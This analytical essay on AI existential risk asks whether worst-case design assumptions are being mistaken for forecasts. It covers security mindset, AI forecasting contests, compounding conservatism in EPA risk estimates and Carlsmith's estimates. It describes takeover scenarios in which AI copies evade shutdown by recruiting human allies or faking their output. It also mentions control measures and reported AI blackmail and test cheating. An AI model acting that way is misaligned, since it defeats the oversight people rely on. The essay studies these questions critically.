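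These cases are a good reason to distrust a quick "that can't be done". They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence could do any particular thing, because Yudkowsky picked them from the attacks that worked. The attacks also worked only under certain conditions. The phone had to keep using its key for about an hour, and the broadcast needed a hacked cellphone nearby to receive it. Writing on Nintil in 2022, Ricón distinguished leaking data from an isolated computer, which researchers have done in several ways, from breaking into or out of one without physical contact. He knew of nobody who had shown how to break in or out this way, even in theory.

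### How security advice becomes a probability

Yudkowsky's confidence also draws on his view of the people who would build a superintelligence. He set out this view in 2017 in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral divides Schneier's habit of thought in two. The first part, ordinary paranoia, means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will steal the file of user passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the computer can still decrypt the file, and an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, because an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest.

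The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that the file stays secret. Coral would store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Coral uses the term "security mindset" only for people who have both skills.

As an exercise, Coral suggests replacing a hopeful statement such as "nobody can guess the password" with facts that a designer can check. Suppose every password is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, which is more than a quadrillion. Suppose also that the system makes an attacker wait a second between guesses on each connection, and that the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections and gives up within a month. The attacker can then make at most about 800 billion guesses, so the chance of success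 is below one in a thousand. Anyone who doubts this figure can point to the fact they think is wrong.

In the same dialogue, Coral gives a prediction as well as advice. Coral tells Amber that people with a security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, but people without it "always fail at security if the system is at all complex".

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, quantifies this. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people will fool the drones into handing out money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. Amber asks Coral to advise him anyway, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

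Coral replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Shlegeris used, where help multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that made his odds five times better would still leave them at 200,000 to 1 against, so his chance of success would remain practically zero. The same help would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%.

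Here the engineering advice becomes a probability. The curve only shows how help changes a given starting chance, so Coral has to get that chance from somewhere else. Coral argues that Topaz lacks even ordinary paranoia, that nobody has worked out good practices for so new a product, and that people with the deeper skill are rare. As evidence of rarity, Coral mentions the insecurity of the Internet and the many well-funded websites that require passwords to mix letters, numbers and punctuation, which steers people towards "Password1!" and away from a long, random phrase. These examples show that poor security is common, but not how often new projects fail. Coral also never breaks the million down into checkable facts, whereas the earlier dialogue did this for the password. Coral then extends the argument to AI by suggesting that the same difficulty may arise in any complex system under strong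 optimization.

One commenter asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. A good security thinker, this commenter argued, would give much more weight to the possibility of being mistaken. The commenter also cited PayPal, which owed much of its success to fighting fraud even though its founders had not foreseen the problem. Another commenter, who had worked for a company that advised businesses on fraud, agreed that even large, successful firms handle it badly, but said that fraud makes up only a tiny fraction of their costs each year. If the experts were right, this commenter wrote, the world financial system should be about to collapse.

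Someone replied that small holes can unexpectedly grow. Coral also accepts that fixing bugs as they appear makes sense when a failure destroys nothing important. But the objection about calibration seems right, and it affects what Amber should do. If Coral's odds were too pessimistic by a factor of 10,000, Topaz would face odds of 100 to 1. The same advice would then raise his chance from about 1% to about 5%, which might well be worth an afternoon of Coral's time.

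### An argument without superpowers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such an AI would take far more computing than running one copy, so as soon as training finished, the same machines could run a great many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines.

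Karnofsky thinks that so many AIs would probably find a way around people's attempts to switch the machines off, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by faking their output so that the company believes they are working. He admits that the details are speculative, and he assumes that the AIs coordinate against people without addressing why they would.

Ricón concedes a lot to the sceptics by ruling out advanced nanotechnology, AIs that rapidly redesign themselves, and powers of manipulation beyond those of the best human con artist. His AI still has speed, perfect memory and better planning. He pictures a company like Google whose staff share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than normal, and he believes it could threaten humanity's existence given enough time. This opponent is more capable than Karnofsky's, but each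 of its abilities is an exaggerated form of a familiar one.

Much of the omnipotence charge doesn't apply to this forecast. Karnofsky's AIs, in enormous numbers, need only do what people of ordinary ability already do: break into computers, earn money and win allies. None of this requires a mind that can get whatever it wants, which is the idea Hawking's cat refutes. Ricón is worried about an AI in a connected economy, where almost anonymous customers can rent computers and people do much of their business through screens. Cegłowski's desert island is a weak objection to that worry, since Ricón agrees that an AI sent to the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest.

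To reject this argument, a critic has to dispute points such as the cost of running a copy or the security of the places where copies could run. Ricón himself points out that loading a model as large as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, takes about 350 gigabytes of memory, so an AI could not spread to ordinary hacked computers, and guarding a handful of large data centres might contain it. Some of his reviewers thought he was too optimistic about those data centres and about how far people could compress a model. This is an engineering disagreement that further work could settle.

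Karnofsky's argument still assumes one great power, the ability to coordinate. Hundreds of millions of people have never kept a secret or agreed on a single plan, but his AIs must do something close to both. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, but that is a claim about how AIs behave, and it needs evidence.

### The forecast that people will keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposite forecast in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI must gain power as a result. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare a capable AI with people who use AI, and doubt that the AI alone would be more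 intelligent in any useful sense.

Chess is an obvious counterexample, since a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real-world tasks are like chess. In many others, they think, most of the remaining error is irreducible, because it comes from chance in the world itself, and people are already close to the limit. They make two predictions on this basis:

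- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Both abilities could help an AI turn capability into power, so these predictions are central to the dispute. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, responds to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It compares placing the limit at today's best humans to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters.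 The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found "superforecasters", a small group who did much better, and later researchers improved on individual superforecasters by combining their predictions. Evolution also didn't select people for their ability to forecast elections accurately.

This history is a good reason to distrust claims that people have reached a limit, but it doesn't show how much improvement is still possible. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example, because people may be closer to the limit there than in a field such as energy generation.

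### Forecasting contests in 2026

The forecasting prediction has had a fairly direct test. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly matches professional forecasters against AI systems, or "bots", on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Using such questions matters because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, researchers who test AI on past events often find that information about the outcome has leaked into the test. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

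| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places but held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

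The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 and projected that the models would catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

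That result is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. ForecastBench also takes some questions from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price for these. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat the price they were shown, so a system could do well on these questions by copying it. The Metaculus contest is better evidence, because its professionals competed at the same time as the AI systems.

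So far, these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was that AI would not get meaningfully better than people, not that it would stay worse. But the bots have improved quickly. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. Matching the best humans wouldn't show whether the bots were about to level off or pull ahead.

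In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI Futures Project's reply, calls the prediction "a great test case" and admits that he has never found a decisive refutation of it. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published in August 2026, he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

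Even then, the gains might be modest. Alexander imagines a prediction market in which skilled humans have settled on 50% for an event that will happen. By his rough estimates, the best possible AI would on average assign it between 54% and 62%. This would be valuable to an investor or a general, but it is far from the omniscience that Cegłowski mocks. Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects even smaller gains. He co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% at forecasting football games and film revenues.

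Yet in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turned out to be right about forecasting. There is good reason to agree, because chance limits how well anyone can predict an election but has much less effect on whether malicious code works. Ricón similarly expects AI to surprise people with new cyberattacks, because computers follow strict rules, but is very sceptical of plans to start a civil war through a long chain of small accidents.

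### Persuasion against self-interest

The persuasion prediction is much harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which participants talked to an AI and then said whether they believed a claim, or decided whether to give up a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a claim, and they often give to charity willingly, so either result would be weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard to let it out. A convincing experiment would have to let the AI talk people into doing themselves real harm, which researchers can't ethically allow. There is no test comparable to the Metaculus contest, and the prediction remains open.

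Yudkowsky once ran a version of the experiment in which he played an AI and tried to persuade volunteers to let him out of an imaginary box. He reported several successes but never released the transcripts. Even with the transcripts, the results would be evidence about what a person can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict that an AI could not do much better than a person.

The AI Futures Project suggests that someone who had only known their own village would not have predicted a politician as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. Ricón thinks persuasion depends more on the audience. Hitler gained power by exploiting a humiliation that many Germans already felt, and no speaker could have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making.

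Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both abilities, that would be only partly reassuring. Con artists already persuade people to hand over their savings, and an AI that was no more persuasive could talk to millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions count much more against Yudkowsky's forecast of overwhelming ability than against Karnofsky's, which assumes only human-level ability. Against Karnofsky, they have to rely on their other claim, that auditing, monitoring and limits on access can stop capable AIs from gaining power. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls would help while AI is near the human level, but doubts they would work for much longer.

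### Making the forecast and using the design reply

Requiring an AI to stay safe even if it became omnipotent is compatible with predicting that a superintelligence would defeat us. But the reply from cryptography supports only the requirement, so it gives critics no reason to believe the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who make both claims therefore need to say which one they are defending, and accept that evidence affects the two differently. Suppose that in two years the bots have stopped improving after matching the best human forecasters. A designer who assumes a far more capable AI would have no reason to change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares would have some reason to be less confident that a superintelligence could outplan everybody else, and they could not dismiss the evidence by saying that its power was only an assumption.

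## The objection that a worst case is not a probability

People can easily mistake a worst-case design assumption for a forecast. For example, someone might assume an AI that can get past any barrier, find that no known safeguard would stop it, and conclude that catastrophe is likely. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't address how likely such an AI is. Several critics of AI risk object to something like this mistake, but most of them are making a different complaint, and answering one complaint often doesn't answer the others.

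### Schneier on nightmare scenarios

Schneier, who described the security mindset, also made this exact objection. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he recalled a conference where a moderator asked a panel of security experts for their nightmare scenarios, and they described attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Later that day, Schneier answered that his nightmare is people who keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He objects to imagining the worst outcome and then acting as though it were certain.

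He gives four reasons. People who think this way look at what could go wrong with an action and neglect what they would gain from it. They expect anyone who proposes the action to prove that disaster is impossible. They can defend any position or its opposite, since a nuclear power station might melt down, but a country without one might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. And they treat ignorance as grounds for alarm, because the less people know, the more disasters they can imagine.

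The same argument applies to AI. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but refusing to build one might leave everyone to die of a plague it would have cured. Worst-case thinking can't help anyone choose between these possibilities. The demand for a proof of impossibility also resembles ARC's rule that one plausible story of failure is enough to reject a training method. That rule is sensible for researchers deciding what to work on next, but it would forbid almost everything if applied to what a society may do.

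In *Nightmare Scenario*, Evans (2012) takes up Schneier's argument and adds the "1% doctrine", which Dick Cheney reportedly advocated as US vice president. Under this doctrine, a government should respond to a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe as if it were a certainty. A government that follows it will do the same thing whether the chance is 1% or 100%, so evidence about which is right won't change its response.

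Schneier, however, thinks worst-case thinking produces bad systems as well as bad decisions. His example is airport security, where screeners have harassed 93-year-olds. This is in tension with his praise for people who look for ways to make things fail, but the difference is probably in how much the precautions burden people. A longer key is almost no trouble for a cryptographer, whereas every extra attacker an airport plans for means more delay and indignity for passengers. So the common formula that worst cases are fine for design but not for forecasting is slightly more permissive about design than Schneier is.

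### What a failed test shows

A design fails a worst-case test if it is unsafe under even one condition that the threat model allows. The probability of disaster, however, depends on how often such conditions occur. A design that fails the test has not been proven safe, but it may still work well for a hundred years.

Failing a very strict test is only slight evidence that a design is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of designs are dangerous and all of them fail the test, but so do 90% of the safe designs. Out of 100 designs, 30 dangerous ones and 63 safe ones fail, so a design that fails has a 32% chance of being dangerous, barely higher than the initial 30%. With an easier test that only 10% of safe designs failed, that chance would be about 81%.

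No dangerous design passes in this example, so any design that passes is safe, however strict the test is. Cryptographers set extreme tests because they want to rely on the designs that pass. Someone who cites the failures as evidence of doom is relying on the test's least informative result. The omnipotence test is about as strict as a test can be, and presumably every existing AI would fail it, so a failure is very little evidence of which AIs are likely to hurt anyone.

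The exception is adversarial selection, which Phuong classifies as a reason to believe that things will go badly. When something is searching for a design's failures, even a rare failure is cause for concern.

### The mistake in numbers

A worked example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be, and that people can also make it in the opposite direction.

Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of being misaligned. A misaligned AI might be nearly unstoppable, in which case catastrophe follows with probability 0.95. Or it might be strong but limited, in which case the probability is 0.2. Suppose, finally, that the chance of its being nearly unstoppable is 0.2. Then the chance of catastrophe is

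0.3 × (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.

Changing only the chance that the AI is nearly unstoppable gives the following results.

| Chance that the AI is nearly unstoppable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 (worst case ruled out) | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| 1 (worst case treated as certain) | 0.285 |

Someone who implicitly treats the worst case as certain, when it is only possible, gets 0.285, nearly three times the correct figure. A critic might answer that nobody has shown an AI to be unstoppable, and leave that case out. This treats an unproven case as impossible and gives 0.06, a little over half the correct figure.

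The example also shows why a designer might reasonably spend most of their time on an unlikely case. The nearly unstoppable AI has a one-in-five chance, but it contributes more than half of the total, 0.057 of 0.105. A safeguard that worked perfectly against a limited AI but did nothing against a nearly unstoppable one would leave that 0.057 in place.

Nobody can tell from the final figure alone whether someone has confused a design assumption with a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares sincerely expect a superintelligence to win, so they would put the chance in the table's left-hand column close to 1, and a high figure follows from their beliefs. They may be wrong about the AI's power, but they haven't made that mistake.

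### How caution compounds

Several modest assumptions can together produce the same inflation, even if none looks like a worst case. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying three uncertain quantities that are independent and equally spread out. Each is lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it is as likely to be five times higher than the middle value as five times lower. To be safe, the analyst sets each quantity at its 95th percentile, a value with only a 5% chance of being too low.

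The product is much more extreme than the 95th percentile the analyst may take it to be, because three independent quantities seldom all come out high together. In logarithms, each value lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and the three add up to 4.935. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or about 1.73, times that of a single quantity, so the product lies 4.935/1.73, or about 2.85, standard deviations above the middle. That is near the 99.8th percentile, which makes the chance of an underestimate about one in 450 instead of the one in twenty the analyst intended.

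The size of the exaggeration depends on how widely each quantity is spread. If each quantity's 95th percentile is five times its median, the analyst's figure is 125 times the median risk, whereas the real 95th percentile is about 16 times the median. The average risk is about four times the median, because a few very high values pull it up, so the analyst's figure is about 30 times the average. If the three quantities rose and fell together, the analyst's figure would equal the real 95th percentile.

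Chemical regulators have done this. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cancer risk from pollutants. Its staff estimated how much of a substance factories emit, how much of it people take in, and how much cancer each dose causes, and at each stage they tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst who multiplies five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, will overstate the expected risk by a factor of 32.

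Some of the assumptions were odd. For the "maximum individual risk", the staff imagined a person who spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones. To convert doses from mice to people, they compared surface areas rather than weights, which raised the estimated risk by a factor of about 13. The agency gave priority to benzene from one kind of chemical plant based on an emissions estimate about five times higher than its final one. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, analysts tried just two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk they got was 35,000 times the lowest.

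The EPA's staff openly called their figure a "plausible upper bound", and most of the officials who received it knew it was not a best estimate. But the officials usually received no other figure, and few realised how many upward adjustments had gone into it. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to estimate the risk and officials to decide how cautious to be, and they argued that the agency had mixed the two jobs.

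They also thought the practice could make people less safe. Officials could still rank the dangers correctly if every estimate were too high by the same factor, but some estimates contain more cautious assumptions than others. If analysts have inflated one risk by a factor of 32 and another hardly at all, an official may spend the budget on the smaller danger.

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, found the same pattern in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up polluted sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of people exposed at a site should face a risk above its goal. In its guidance, it then told analysts to combine cautious assumptions in a way that unintentionally demanded far cleaner sites than that limit required.

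The charge of exaggeration was disputed. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, scientists' proposed reassessments of arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride lowered the estimated risks, generally by about a factor of ten. But in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency defended risk assessors against members of Congress who thought them overcautious. The arithmetic of compounding is the same whoever was right about each chemical.

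### Critics with a different complaint

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known critics of AI risk estimates, say that the probabilities have no basis, but not that anyone has turned a worst case into a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

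Probability estimates vary. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's overall record is a poor guide to how well they estimate very small risks. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so their scores are almost the same. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of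 a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, F would need about a hundred million.

These figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which lets luck hide the difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough on the logarithmic score. That is still more than almost anyone makes in a lifetime, so a good record on elections is poor evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a far smaller one.

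Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages them to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons for underestimates because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for governments, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

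This complaint is nearly the reverse of Schneier's. Schneier regrets that people have given up on probabilities and speculate about what is possible instead, and he recommends proper risk analysis. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such analysis isn't available for extinction by AI, so someone who gives up the worst case has no reliable probability to use instead.

Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute comes closer to his objection. They call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of observation now would reveal whether it will happen. Catastrophic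 misalignment is speculative in their view, like the asteroid, because the case for it rests on assumptions about AI that may turn out to be false.

That fairly describes an argument that begins "suppose an AI were all-powerful". But the asteroid is a strange example for anyone who wants to avoid probabilities. The 2% estimate was sound given the evidence at the time, and it gave astronomers a reason to keep measuring. Calling a risk speculative means that research might rule it out, not that it is small in the meantime.

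In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for offering parables instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute because their company, Mechanize, works on AI, and they open by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. Their main complaint is that the book makes no testable predictions about the AIs that come before superintelligence. They also discuss six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants, that the book's online appendix lists as signs of alien motives, and reply that all six are distinctly human.

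Two of Barnett and colleagues' arguments do depend on the difference between possible and probable. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of colleagues with cookies and none of superintelligences. The other argument concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI ignore its training. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the bizarre behaviour that jailbreaks cause as a hint of how a smarter AI might act in unfamiliar surroundings. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in an environment where its inputs are chosen adversarially. This is almost exactly Schneier's objection, because a jailbreak shows that a failure exists but not that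 ordinary use will lead to it.

The separate charge of unfalsifiability doesn't show that a theory is improbable. If a theory predicts nothing about today's AIs, their behaviour isn't evidence for or against it. Its supporters then have less reason to be confident, but so do people who reject it because today's chatbots behave well.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to calculating probabilities and thresholds for existential risk from AI at all, because numbers make an author seem more objective than the subject allows. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk and found such calculations to be very common. Their "AI X-risk heuristic" is a list of questions for readers of these papers, including whether the author presents the risk as a calculable event, whether the argument considers economics and politics, and whether the author stands to gain from the attention. They want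 people to look less at the greatest possible harm and more at the chips, companies and laws on which any future AI will depend.

Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's apt phrase for this mistake, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a speaker starts with "if this technology existed" and soon talks as though it did. However, they sometimes make the opposite mistake and read a precaution as a prediction. They call SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, alarmist and quote its concern with "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A lawmaker can ask companies to prepare for such models without predicting that they will cause a catastrophe, just as a building code can require a hospital to withstand an earthquake that may never come.

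### Power as a separate step

One reply to Schneier's objection is that careful estimates of AI risk already avoid the mistake. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He breaks the argument into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
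| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AI that never seeks power in unintended ways than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed AIs seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until AIs have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
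| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith accounts for the AI's power mainly in the claim about disempowerment, where he gives people a better than even chance of stopping AIs that have already done great harm. If he had assumed an unstoppable AI, he would have given this claim 100%, and his total would be about 13%. If he had also assumed that people will be able to build highly capable AI by 2070, the total would be about 20%. He made neither assumption, and he writes that he puts less weight than some others on a sudden leap in capabilities or on a single system taking over the world.

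Other papers use a similar structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes separate claims about AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, and about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is more sceptical, also treats disempowerment as a separate claim. It argues that even if an AI would find power useful for many goals, this doesn't show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. A critic can be this precise only because the steps are separate. If the argument simply assumed an AI that wants power and always gets it, a critic could only dispute the whole scenario.

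Separating the steps doesn't make the numbers reliable. Carlsmith describes his estimates as subjective probabilities for imprecisely defined claims. They are also subject to the compounding that troubled the EPA. If he had raised each of the first five figures by a quarter, no single change would look outrageous, but the total would triple to about 16%.

A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite error and set a probability too low by treating linked steps as independent. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages, given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied. Trump won the nomination. The estimate was probably too low because a candidate strong enough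 to survive the early stages has a better than even chance in the later ones. Carlsmith's method guards against this error in principle, because he asks how likely each claim is once the earlier ones have come true. This is hard in practice, because it means imagining a world in which AIs have already caused enormous damage and judging whether people there could still stop them.

### What uncertainty does to the number

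In its essay disputing the limits on forecasting, the AI Futures Project also replied to the idea of speculative risk. It doubts that the risk from AI differs in kind from the risk of nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%, and forecasters who don't know it disagree widely about both. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group accepts that the AI case is harder, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

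Its more important argument is that ignorance is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others pointed out that this required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily elsewhere, and that most alarming predictions fail. Because the second group was cautious about evidence, it treated a likely disaster as unlikely.

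The general point is right, and the 0.06 in the worked example illustrates it too. But it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't advise governments to do nothing. They recommend measures that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. One virus that did spread also can't show how often speculative fears come true. The AI Futures Project anticipates this objection by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks people only to use their best judgement.

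Uncertainty is not a reason to give a high probability. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, doesn't want to sound overconfident, and says 5%. Geologists' estimates imply about one in 14,000. The friend has assumed that anything he knows little about has at least a one-in-twenty chance of happening, and someone who says "we can't rule it out, so call it 5%" about AI is making the same assumption.

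People's answers to such questions can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the American public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then had them complete the phrase "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be very wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

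Everyone who discusses AI policy relies on some view of how large the risk is, but words such as "negligible" and "serious" mean different things to different people. Forecasters who defend rough probabilities usually claim only that a number can be compared with somebody else's and revised as evidence comes in. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still assuring readers that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

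The example shows that a rough number can be useful, but it comes from a field with many earlier wars and troop movements to learn from. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that extinction has no such precedents. It does suggest that forecasters should publish their reasons and say what would change their minds, so that readers can see whether a figure such as 10% came from evidence, a worst case or a wish to sound humble.

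### How often people make the mistake

Chemical regulators have a documented history of treating a worst case as a probability. The EPA's guidelines openly aimed for an upper bound, and officials then used it to set priorities without a better estimate. People have also read planners' worst cases for flu and climate change as predictions.

There is much less evidence of this mistake in work on AI. Schneier was writing about terrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object that the estimates lack a foundation, Barnett and colleagues that the theory lacks evidence, and Bareis and colleagues that authors calculate at all. None of them accuses anyone of taking a requirement such as the omnipotence test, watching every design fail it, and reporting the failures as a probability of doom. The most detailed estimates assign a separate probability to the AI's power. Perhaps the closest to a clear case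 is Coral's step from good advice about passwords to million-to-one odds against Mr. Topaz.

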